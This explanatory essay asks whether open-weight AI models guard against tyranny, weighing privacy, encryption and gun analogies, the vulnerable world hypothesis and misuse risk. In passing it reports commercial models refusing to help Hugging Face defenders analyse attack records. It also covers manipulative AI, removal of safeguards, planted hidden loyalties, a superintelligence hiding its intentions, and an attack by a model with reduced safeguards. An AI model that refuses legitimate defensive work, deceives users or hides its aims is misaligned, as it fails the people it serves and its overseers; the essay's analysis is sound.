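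In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), Alex Gladstein, who trains activists to use AI with the Human Rights Foundation, argues for open-weight models on privacy grounds. He imagines a dissident in a country such as Iran planning the next day's protest with an AI assistant. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions. Her government might then demand them, or a spy or rogue employee might steal them. Many people under authoritarian governments also lack the credit card that a closed service usually requires, whereas anyone with internet access can download an open-weight model.

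Gladstein describes tools activists have made with AI, including apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. But he admits that running AI locally is "still in the early stages", and that phone-sized models are too weak for the agents activists need. This is a serious gap in his argument, because an activist who needs a capable agent today may have to choose between a weak private model and a stronger one on someone else's computers.

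At 4 bits per parameter, an eight-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K3 is about 350 times that size, too large for a laptop. Estimates that put open models only months behind the frontier describe models like Kimi K3, not models that fit on a laptop. Small models are still useful for narrow jobs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes one that runs on a phone without a signal and diagnoses diseased cassava leaves for farmers in East Africa. A newspaper or trade union could run a larger model for its readers or members, but they would have to trust the organisation with their questions.

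### Where the protection falls short

Freezing a model also preserves its bias. The DeepSeek models that repeated Chinese government narratives would still do so on a dissident's laptop. Comparing models can expose this kind of bias, but only if the models' makers don't share it. Models that learned from the same sources, or from one another's answers, might all repeat the same mistake.

A frozen model also has no information about events after its training. Someone who wants to know whether the army has split needs fresh reports, and a local advisor must get them from websites or search engines that other people control. A government that blocks independent news could distort the advisor's answers without changing its weights. Police who seize the computer can also read what is stored on it.

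Most people use hosted chatbots, and few will make the effort to install a model before a crisis. Local advisors could still matter if a few key people had them. Organisers could plan in private, and journalists could check official claims and publish what they found. But a warning on one person's laptop doesn't protect neighbours who get their news from a chatbot controlled by the people seizing power.

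### Can an AI advisor help people resist?

Some of the best evidence on resisting persuasion comes from studies without an advisor. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) showed some participants a short notice before a conversation with a persuasive AI. The notice warned them that people can instruct AI models to persuade, and that models may present information selectively. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) instead labelled manipulative replies during a conversation and explained the tactics behind them. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) came closest to an independent advisor. A separate open-weight model read each exchange, and an animated dog barked when the model detected manipulation.

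| Study | Participants | Source of the warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | 3,208 | A fixed notice | Opinions changed about 48% less |
| Smith and colleagues | 488 | The manipulative AI's own record of its tactics | Beliefs shifted 78% less towards the AI's hidden goal |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | 150, in five groups | An open-weight model on the researchers' server | People followed 54% of manipulative suggestions, down from 72% |

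The most impressive result depends on information that a real user would not have. Smith and colleagues built the manipulative AI themselves, so they could take the tactic labels from its own plans. When they used another model to identify the tactics from the conversation alone, it agreed with human judges little more than chance would predict, though the judges agreed only moderately with each other. A local advisor would also have to identify tactics from the conversation alone, and a small one would probably do worse.

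The alerts in *AI Watchdog* came from a model that had to work from the conversation itself, which makes the result more relevant. But the participants were planning a trip to Paris and researching a work presentation, so the result may not apply to decisions like whether to obey a new government. Only one of four versions, a warning that users could dismiss, clearly reduced compliance. Requiring a written reply or teaching people about manipulation beforehand produced no clear benefit. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that a future version could run on the user's own device, but the 70-billion-parameter model they used would need about 35 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits per parameter, which is more than most laptops have.

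*LLM Wardens* (2026) reports that manipulators were less successful when a second AI privately advised the user, both in simulations and with real people. It mentions local models only as a possible future way to protect privacy. These studies suggest that a separate AI can help, but they do not show whether one weak enough to run at home could counter a persuader with far more computing power.

Warnings may also work less well when the persuader offers strong evidence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken the AI's effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. The AI in that study was arguing against false beliefs, but a propagandist who could make lies look equally well supported might also overcome a warning.

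Exposing a chatbot's bias can also help people who never install a model. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that people rated a chatbot as less persuasive after being warned that it was politically biased. Journalists or watchdog groups could therefore protect some users of a hosted chatbot by asking it the same political questions every day and publishing any sudden change in its answers. They could use open models for comparison, but the Times' investigation of Grok shows that access to the hosted service is enough.

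## Are open weights like encryption or an armed citizenry?

Supporters of open weights often compare them with strong encryption and with firearms, which private citizens have held against the wishes of governments. Published weights are as hard to recall as published encryption software, and governments may struggle to restrict them for similar reasons. But encryption lets someone with a laptop keep messages secret from an intelligence agency, and few uses of an AI model give an individual that kind of advantage over a state. Models are more like guns in that their effect depends on how many people have them and how well those people are organised, but there is little evidence that armed citizens prevent tyranny.

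### The dispute over encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, governments and armies did nearly all the advanced work on it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, in which each person has a public key that others use to encrypt messages and a secret key that decrypts them. Two people could now write privately without first meeting to exchange a key. In June 1991 the software engineer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that used public-key cryptography to encrypt email.

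Zimmermann's reasons were political. He told Congress in *Testimony of Philip Zimmermann* (1993) that steaming open paper letters was like fishing with a hook and line, while scanning everyone's email was like driftnet fishing. He warned that democracies sometimes elect very bad people, and that a government able to watch its opponents' every move might be "the last government we ever elect". He also read out an email from someone in Latvia who took comfort that PGP had already spread from the Baltic to the Far East, in case a dictatorship took over Russia. Supporters of open weights make much the same argument about copies that people download before a crisis.

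*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) recounts how the US government tried to keep its access to private messages. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while two government agencies each held half of every chip's key. The agencies would release the halves to police who had legal authority for a wiretap. Of the 320 public comments, two were positive. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could encrypt their calls and disable police access. Officials then proposed that private companies hold the keys instead.

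The government also classified encryption as a munition and generally refused to let companies export software with keys longer than 40 bits. Many companies couldn't afford to make two versions, so they sold the weak one at home as well. Posting a program on the internet counted as exporting it, and the government investigated Zimmermann for three years after PGP turned up abroad but never charged him. The engineer Phil Karn learned that he could freely export a book containing encryption code but needed a licence to export a disk with the same code.

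Daniel Bernstein challenged these rules in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had asked whether he could publish an encryption program he had written, and officials had told him he needed a licence. A federal appeals court ruled for him by two to one in May 1999. Fletcher (1999) reasoned in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as economists use graphs. The licensing system had no firm time limit and no review by a judge, so officials could suppress that expression indefinitely.

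Fletcher's reasoning fits weights badly because it relied on people writing source code for other people to read, and nobody can read billions of numbers. The dissenting judge, T.G. Nelson, considered encryption code mainly a tool for making computers do something, which is a better description of weights. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) nevertheless argues that the First Amendment's protection of speech limits the government's power to restrict open models. Fletcher's objection to unlimited official discretion might help that argument if judges decided that weights were speech. But *Bernstein* is a weak precedent because the court later withdrew the opinion (IT Law Wiki, *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*).

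### Why the restrictions fell

In September 1999 the White House lifted nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption products. Some people conclude from this that governments can't control anything so easy to copy. A reader commenting on *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, an essay from the gun-rights group Open Source Defense, wrote that the encryption dispute was "won by being impossible to stop more than any legal argument".

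People who took part in the dispute mostly remember it differently. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed 11 of them about why the government gave up on holding encryption keys. Most thought the industry's fear of losing foreign customers was decisive. Microsoft and others argued that foreigners wouldn't buy products the US government could unlock, and had plenty of alternatives. In 1993 a trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market and 133 American ones. The European Commission rejected the American plan in 1997, which ended hopes of an international system. One senior official called PGP "background noise" because it was so hard to use, and he could not recall any policy paper for the president that treated the court cases as important.

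These recollections came more than 20 years later, and only a fifth of the people Jarvis and Martin approached agreed to talk. One former NSA official disagreed and called the court rulings the main cause. Still, several officials who made or carried out the policy gave the commercial explanation. There is a clear parallel in AI, where chip makers and cloud companies now lobby for open weights and Chinese models are the foreign alternative. The parallel is weaker for the leading AI labs. In the 1990s, the biggest software companies wanted to sell strong encryption to everyone, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money from models whose weights they don't publish.

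The US government continued to read people's messages after losing the public argument over encryption. Jarvis and Martin describe BULLRUN, a secret programme in which the NSA tried to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence international standards. According to Signal's *NDSS Keynote* (2024), governments and companies were conducting mass surveillance on a scale "unimaginable in the 1990s". A government that failed to ban open weights could similarly try to plant a hidden loyalty in a popular model.

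### How a cheap key defeats a rich attacker

An attacker without the key to a message can try every possible key until one works. A key of k bits has 2^k possible values, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, explained that encrypting with a 128-bit key usually takes the user little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key.

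They estimated that an intelligence agency with $300 million to spend on custom chips could find a 56-bit key in 12 seconds on average. For a key of k bits, the same machine would need 12 × 2^(k − 56) seconds:

| Key length | Average time to find the key |
|---|---|
| 40 bits (the usual export limit) | 0.0002 seconds |
| 56 bits | 12 seconds |
| 75 bits | 73 days |
| 90 bits | 6,500 years |
| 128 bits | 1.8 million billion years |

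An agency that spent 1,000 times as much, or $300 billion, would cancel out only about ten extra bits. Better chips don't help it much either. Blaze and colleagues assumed that the computing power available at a given price would double every 18 months, so users could keep pace for 20 years by adding 14 bits. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, paid for the report, according to IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996). Its members stood to gain from looser export rules, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

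The calculation assumes that the attacker has no shortcut, and nobody can tell for certain by examining a cipher whether one exists. Attackers can also bypass the cipher by stealing the key, hacking the phone or threatening its owner. *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (Rogaway, 2015) cites figures that put the NSA's 2013 budget at $10.3 billion, including $1 billion for "cryptanalysis and exploitation services".

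Encryption also protects people only if they control their own keys. In his lecture slides, Rogaway warns that cryptography "doesn't always favor the weak", and shows a system in which a central authority issues everyone's secret keys. That authority can read everything, as the US government could have done with the Clipper chip. A developer has a similar advantage when people can use its AI model only through its own service, so the comparison does support letting people hold their own copies of the model.

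### Does any use of AI share this property?

Most uses of AI don't give the weaker side the advantage that encryption does. If two sides are searching the same software for flaws, analysing messages or writing propaganda, the side with more chips and a better model can usually do more. A citizen can't make a small change to a downloaded model that forces the government to do a trillion times as much work, the way they can by lengthening an encryption key.

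Some uses of open weights are closer to encryption. A model running on a citizen's own computer keeps their questions private, however powerful the government's models are. But the privacy comes from where the model runs, so a weak model provides as much of it as a strong one. Checking a weights file against a published fingerprint also takes little computation and can detect a forged file even if the forger is very rich, but this protection comes from cryptography and would work for any file.

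The most promising use may be proving mathematically that a program has no flaws of a particular kind. Finding such a proof can take a strong model and a lot of computing, but an ordinary laptop can often check it. If the proof is correct, even a more powerful attacker gains nothing by looking for that kind of flaw. But a proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to specify, and few large systems have one that is close to complete. The proof also doesn't have to come from an open model, since a court could accept one from a company it distrusted if it could check the proof independently. Open weights would matter mainly if every company refused to help.

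### Madison's armed citizens

The classic argument that an armed public deters tyranny comes from *Federalist No. 46* (1788), a newspaper essay by James Madison supporting the proposed US constitution. Madison imagined the federal government turning its army against the people. He calculated that the country could support at most 25,000 or 30,000 soldiers, who would face a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens.

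Madison relied on institutions as well as weapons. State governments that people trusted would organise the militia, and its officers would be chosen from among the citizens. He thought Europeans might be able to overthrow their kings with weapons alone, but he was sure they could if they also had their own local governments.

Modern versions of the argument focus more on individual gun ownership. In *The Embarrassing Second Amendment* (1989), the law professor Sanford Levinson argued that a state can suppress an uprising more easily if it knows the public is unarmed, because it doesn't have to worry about its soldiers being shot. The Supreme Court recognised an individual right to own guns in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008). It accepted that people in the founding era saw the militia as a safeguard against tyranny, but acknowledged that small arms might be useless against modern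 bombers and tanks.

Several scholars reject this reading of history. Dennis Henigan argued in *Arms, Anarchy and the Second Amendment* (1991) that the Constitution can't contain a private right to revolt, because it gives Congress the power to use the militia to suppress insurrections. Carl Bogus argued in *The Hidden History of the Second Amendment* (1998) that Madison wrote the amendment largely to reassure Southerners that they would keep the militias they used to control enslaved people. Saul Cornell's *A Well-Regulated Militia* (2006) describes bearing arms as a civic duty that governments regulated closely. These criticisms concern what the amendment meant, and leave open whether armed citizens deter tyrants.

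Open Source Defense applies the argument to AI in an essay. It considers the Second Amendment a better model than the First for protecting dangerous technology, because the Second Amendment approach accepts the danger and responds by spreading the technology widely. It criticises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting the government interfere with their models, and wants them to sue. In *The Right to Bear Technology*, published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Boyle (2025) argues more broadly that Americans owe their technological success to a belief in their right to use technology for expression, leverage and, if necessary, force. She does not discuss open weights. Both Open Source Defense and Andreessen Horowitz invest in technology companies.

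AI undermines Madison's argument that citizens would outnumber the army. They outnumbered it because every fighter was a person and the government could afford to pay only a few of them. A government with most of a country's AI chips could run far more copies of a model than everyone else combined. A model is also less useful on its own than a rifle, because it needs a computer to run on and a way to affect the world.

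Astral Codex Ten compares owning a model with owning land, suggesting that open weights could determine whether people become "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". This comparison works better than the one with guns because it is about making a living without anyone's permission, which doesn't require citizens to overpower anyone.

Open Source Defense has also argued, in a passage reprinted in Shooting News Weekly's *Guns Stop Tyranny By Building a Culture That Values Freedom*, that gun laws make little difference to a rebellion because rebels have already stopped obeying the government. This argument doesn't carry over to AI, because rebels can smuggle rifles or make them in a workshop but can't train a leading model in hiding. They would have to use models that developers had published or someone had leaked before the crisis.

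### Have armed citizens prevented tyranny?

Deterrence is hard to measure because nobody can count the would-be dictators who decided not to try. Individual cases point in both directions. In 1946, armed veterans in Athens, Tennessee, stopped the local political machine from stealing a county election by forcing it to give up ballot boxes. In 1898, armed white supremacists in Wilmington, North Carolina, killed Black residents and overthrew the elected city government. Yemen has one of the world's highest rates of gun ownership, yet Ali Abdullah Saleh held power there for more than three decades. Open Source Defense itself concedes that guns "demonstrably don't" always stop tyranny. It thinks they work mainly by building a culture that values freedom, which is even harder to test.

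The best-known statistics compare ways of resisting a government already in power. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. They attribute much of the difference to participation. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 members, four times as many as the average violent one. Soldiers are more reluctant to attack a large, varied crowd because it is more likely to include their friends and relatives, whereas being shot at gives them a reason to stick together.

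Critics question whether the comparison is fair. People may take up arms because their government is so brutal that peaceful protest looks hopeless. Violent campaigns would then fail more often whatever methods they used. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to adjust for such differences between campaigns, but a statistical adjustment can't capture everything people knew when they chose their methods. In *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley pointed out that many supposedly nonviolent campaigns involved riots. That weakens the case for strict nonviolence, but it does less to support the case for guns, since the rioters were mostly unarmed.

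Both methods have become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that since 2010 fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions and only 8 per cent of violent ones had succeeded. One suggested reason is that movements now rely on digital organising, which governments can monitor. Encryption and private AI advisors could help with this, but Rosenbloom finds in *Cryptography and Collective Power* that cryptography has both helped and hindered grassroots organisers.

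These figures suggest that governments fall more often when their own soldiers and officials stop cooperating than when opponents defeat them in battle. They don't show that gun ownership fails to deter tyranny, because a successful deterrent would prevent the campaign from starting.

### What makes a coup fail

Naunihal Singh's account of military coups explains why cooperation matters so much. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect others to do. Suppose a soldier values being on the winning side at W and upholding the constitution at L, and believes that the coup will succeed with probability q. Defending the government is worth (1 − q)W + L to the soldier, and joining the coup is worth qW. The soldier therefore joins if:

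q > 1/2 + L/(2W)

If W is 10 and L is 4, the soldier joins once the coup seems more than 70 per cent likely to succeed. An army whose members all prefer the constitution could still join the plotters if each soldier expected the others to. A small minority can win this way, but Davidson told Filan that even a third of an army could not defeat the other two-thirds if everyone in the larger group knew they were on the same side. Once a coup appears to have succeeded, soldiers can't safely ask one another what they really think.

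Armed citizens could lower q by making soldiers doubt that the coup will succeed. But shooting at soldiers might reduce L, their willingness to defend the old order, by making them see its supporters as enemies. A public refusal lowers q without that risk. During Spain's attempted coup of February 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and said he had ordered the army to uphold the constitution. Most units stayed in their barracks. Officers had heard the king's order and knew that their colleagues had heard it too.

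South Korea's president declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. Within about three hours, crowds had gathered outside the National Assembly and 190 legislators had voted unanimously to overturn the decree. The soldiers withdrew, and the president lifted martial law before dawn. Very few South Koreans own guns. Two failed attempts show that a coup can collapse without armed citizens, though they can't show how often public refusal works.

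An AI model on each officer's laptop wouldn't create the same shared knowledge. Even if an officer learned from her model that most of the army opposed the coup, she wouldn't know whether her colleagues had learned the same thing. Cryptography may be more useful. Zimmermann explained to Congress that a secret key can also sign a message, so that anyone can check who wrote it and nobody else can forge it. A general could sign a statement that he had not joined the coup, and other officers could trust it even if the plotters used AI to fake his voice. The plotters might still force him to hand over the key.

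All of this assumes that people hold the weapons. If robots obey the president whatever other units do, changing people's expectations won't stop them.

### Comparing the three

| | Encryption | Firearms | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Almost nothing | Materials and manufacturing for every gun | Almost nothing for the file, but each running copy needs chips |
| Who gains the advantage | The person protecting a message, even against a much richer attacker | Usually the side with more fighters and better organisation | Depends on the task, but often the side with the better model and more chips |
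| Other assets needed | An ordinary computer and a safely kept key | Ammunition, training and organisation | Chips, electricity, skilled staff and often legal authority or force |
| Harm from misuse | Hides crimes and hostile plans | Kills and injures directly | Ranges from fraud to help with cyberattacks and possibly biological weapons |
| Can anyone undo a release? | No | Partly, by confiscating guns | No, though authorities can seize computers and restrict commercial use |

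The comparison with encryption is most misleading when it comes to misuse. Encryption can hide a plot, but it can't help someone design a weapon, as an open model might. Open Forum's *Balance of terror* makes a similar objection to comparing open models with open-source software. It argues that the main worry with open models is that people will remove the safeguards and deliberately misuse them, rather than that the models contain bugs.

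Misuse could also get open weights banned. Astral Codex Ten predicts that the government would ban them in a panic as soon as an AI-assisted anthrax attack killed even two people. Such a quick reaction is less certain given that the United States has left most guns legal after many mass shootings, but Britain banned most handguns after the Dunblane school massacre of 1996 and collected them from their owners. After a similar disaster, a government could stop companies from publishing new open models, but it could not collect every copy of the old ones.

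## Do open weights make it impossible to control dangerous AI centrally?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, monitor their use or reliably keep their guardrails in place. Governments could still control the chips that the largest models need, but perhaps only for a few years, until ordinary computers can run equally capable models. Whether that loss of control is acceptable depends on how many people would misuse a powerful model, how well others could defend themselves, and how far the people who would otherwise be in control can be trusted.

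### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out the best-known argument for strong central control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where nobody can put a ball back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck.

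His main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. If people could make bombs at home, a few would use them out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what happened.

Bostrom calls the present state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition". States can't reliably prevent individuals from committing even crimes that nearly everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing under these conditions, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation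 extremely likely. By devastation he means at least 15 per cent of the world's people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false.

He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy enough for individuals or small groups | Home-made nuclear bombs |
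| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate |
| 2b | Many people each do a little damage for their own benefit | Much more severe global warming |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that its users overlook | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Open weights mainly raise the risk of a Type 1 vulnerability. The destructive act would not have to be very easy. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people working for a year to make a biological weapon that could kill billions with a single release. If an AI model could guide such a team, publishing its weights would give the same help to every similar team with enough chips to run it. AI could also create a Type 2a vulnerability among rival powers, with or without open weights.

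Bostrom sees little hope in stopping technological progress altogether, though he favours slowing the most dangerous research and speeding up protective research. He also doubts that changing people's motives would help much. Halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because some technologies would need just one malicious user to cause a catastrophe. The remaining options are much stronger policing within states and much stronger governance among them.

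In Bostrom's most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. At $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of global GDP. An effective global authority would make sure that no state opted out. Bostrom also suggests a milder measure that is closer to the debate about AI. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people wouldn't need their own DNA synthesis machines. A closed AI model works on the same principle, since customers receive only the output and the company can refuse a suspicious request.

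He acknowledges that mass surveillance could help despots prevent rebellion, and that a captured world government might never allow an alternative. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers, but he doubts that states can safely wait for a threat to appear, because a surveillance system takes years to build and there might be only hours or days of warning. He also notes that one superpower able to impose order on everyone else would be enough for the narrow purpose of preventing devastation, but supporters of open weights as a check on power are trying to prevent almost exactly that kind of dominance.

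The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, questions the image of the urn. He argues that new technologies grow out of older ones, so researchers could map the possible paths and find the dangerous ones in advance. This is hard to do for AI, because developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it after training.

Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule adds to the apocalyptic residual. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. If he is right, universal surveillance might produce some of the terrorists it was meant to catch. But a novel is weak evidence, and by Bostrom's reasoning even doubling the residual would raise the risk only modestly.

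### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sees central control as one of the main dangers. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes at length from the essay setting out his position. OpenAI was then serving more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin feared that the same technologies could let a political elite of 500 people, or even a five-person board, rule a whole country. He complained that too many plans to save the world give a small group extreme and opaque power and hope that the group will use it wisely.

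Buterin calls his alternative "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. It means speeding up technologies that make protection easier than attack and work without a central controller. Good air filters, for example, slow an epidemic whoever started it, and nobody has to watch the population for suspects. He also thinks that free societies do best where defence is easy, and his favourite example is Switzerland, which is hard to invade and easy to trade with.

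A follow-up essay, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), responds to the freedom tag by arguing that central authorities are often the source of the risk. Buterin points to Covid, which government-funded research may have caused and which the World Health Organization took years to describe as airborne. The origin of Covid is still disputed, so the WHO's delay is the stronger example. He also thinks armed forces are the most likely cause of an AI disaster, and expects governments to exempt them from any safety rules.

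Buterin has reservations about open weights. He criticises people who want to decentralise AI without strengthening defences. Where attack is easier than defence, he expects either a catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who stays in power permanently. Publishing a model that mainly helped attackers could therefore lead to a power grab. Bostrom similarly thinks that, after bombs had destroyed a few great cities, there would be strong public support for imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

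The objection Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who argued that superintelligence might be only six years away, which would leave too little time to build all these defences. He answered with two temporary measures. Courts could hold people liable for harm done with AI, including the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give those owners good reason to secure it. If that wasn't enough, governments could prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Each industrial AI chip would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running.

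The signatures would cover every such chip at once, so no government could shut down its opponents' chips while keeping its own running. That would make the scheme harder to use for a coup than the American order that took Anthropic's models offline. But Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what only a supercomputer can do today.

Nielsen admires much of Buterin's argument but points out that Buterin doesn't specify how to make the market produce the right technologies, even though he accepts that the pursuit of profit won't do so by itself. Safety is often a public good, which people undersupply because everyone benefits whether or not they pay. In his second essay, Buterin partly responds with new ways to fund public goods, though none has yet funded defences on the scale he wants.

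Nielsen also thinks people are better at giving up dangerous technologies than Buterin suggests, and cites asbestos and the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer. Those successes don't carry over easily to open weights, because a regulator who can stop a factory from making more CFCs can't stop people from copying a file. Any restraint has to come before the weights are published.

### Safeguards and the evidence on misuse

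People can train away a published model's safeguards, but Gomes points out that customers can do the same to a closed model if its developer lets them fine-tune it. That developer can at least inspect the training data and close a customer's account.

Safeguards that an expert can remove may still deter people with less skill or determination. Developers can also measure the danger before release, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned its gpt-oss models as an attacker might and tested the results. Another approach is to keep dangerous abilities out of the weights, so that an attacker would have to teach the model something new rather than just stop it from refusing. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei describes research on modular training by his company and AE Studio as a promising way to make open weights safer, though he doesn't claim that it has solved the problem.

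The evidence that open models could help attackers is much stronger than the evidence of how much harm they have done. For instance, GLM-5.3's working attacks on Firefox were part of a test. The most prominent AI attack of the summer, the July break-in at Hugging Face, involved a closed model. OpenAI's investigation found that the main cause was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

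*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how Hugging Face investigated the attack. Its staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse records of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the evidence in-house. In this case, central control failed to contain the attacker and hindered the defenders. We can't tell from one incident how often that happens, and Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a self-hosted model in reserve.

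### Test first, or wait for a warning?

In a statement for Anthropic, Amodei opposes a ban on open weights but calls for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He describes open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He argues that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop terrorists, since they are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses.

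Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. It makes no difference whether that government publishes its models, because the most dangerous one may be a secret model that only its army and security services can use. He would respond by restricting chip sales to China and stopping large-scale distillation. Both measures would also hurt Anthropic's competitors, although he says protecting the company's business has never been his goal.

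His second concern is misuse, especially in biology. He thinks capable models may be able to turn viruses into pandemic weapons quickly, using widely available materials, while defending against them would take years even in the best case. He therefore rejects the industry letter's suggestion that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. If he is right, d/acc works least well against the threats that could kill the most people. Buterin imagines that in 2042 any modern medical facility can get instructions for making a new vaccine within weeks, but a model published today could be in circulation long before then.

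Amodei doesn't explain what should happen to a model that fails the tests. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, calls Anthropic's position ambiguous for a related reason. The industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so a policy of accepting only harmless open models could keep every leading model closed without a formal ban. The tests Amodei proposes cover hacking, biology and alignment, but not whether keeping a model closed might help its owner seize power.

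Alexander recommended in August 2026 that AI safety advocates stay neutral on open weights for now. He doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run, but thinks campaigning for an early ban would use up political goodwill and fail. He argues that governments resist preparing for disasters and tend to overreact once one has begun, so advocates should demand early action only if the first small disaster, or "foreshock", would come too late to be a useful warning. He thinks it would come too late for a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready, but not for criminal hacking.

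Bioterrorism is the difficult case, though Alexander takes some comfort from how bad most terrorists are at it. In Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups, the median number of deaths is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, so a small attack should alarm governments before a huge one is possible. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempt between those two points.

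A made-up example shows how serious that gap could be. Suppose AI doubles the effectiveness of a biological attack every two months. Going from twice to about 1,000 times as effective would take nine doublings, or 18 months. If someone attempts an attack once every two years on average, the chance of no attempt in those 18 months is about 47 per cent. Alexander thinks more people would try as attacks became easier, and that hacking alone would get the public's attention. But a ban would not stop people from using models they had already downloaded, so his strategy works only if none of those models could enable the much larger attack.

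### How the number of holders changes the risk

Even if nearly everyone who holds a dangerous model is responsible, the risk grows with the number of holders. If each of n independent holders has a probability p of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The figures below are illustrative and assume that p is 0.01 per cent.

| Independent holders | Chance of a disaster in one year | Chance in ten years |
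|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

Going from ten holders to 1,000 adds about 9.4 percentage points to the yearly risk of the disaster. If a power grab would be as bad as the disaster, publication is worthwhile only if it reduces the yearly chance of a power grab by more than 9.4 points. If a power grab would be k times as bad, the threshold is 9.4/k points.

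Davidson's "very made up" estimate is a 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, or about 1 per cent a year if spread evenly over ten years. Even if publishing the weights removed that risk entirely, it would be worthwhile only if a coup were about nine times as bad as the disaster. That seems reasonable for a hack that costs a billion dollars, but it is much harder to accept for a pandemic that meets Bostrom's definition of devastation and kills more than a billion people, unless the coup led to a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

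The result depends heavily on p, which nobody knows. If p were 0.001 per cent, the additional holders would add just under one percentage point to the annual risk of disaster. Preventing every coup would then slightly outweigh the added danger, even if a coup and a disaster were equally bad.

Real holders also differ from one another. A popular model may have millions of users, but most of them have neither the wish nor the skill to cause a disaster. A closed developer counts as one holder in the table but may have millions of customers, some of whom will get past its guardrails. Holders are also not independent, because one successful attack could inspire imitators or prompt everyone to improve their defences.

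### Whom does withholding delay?

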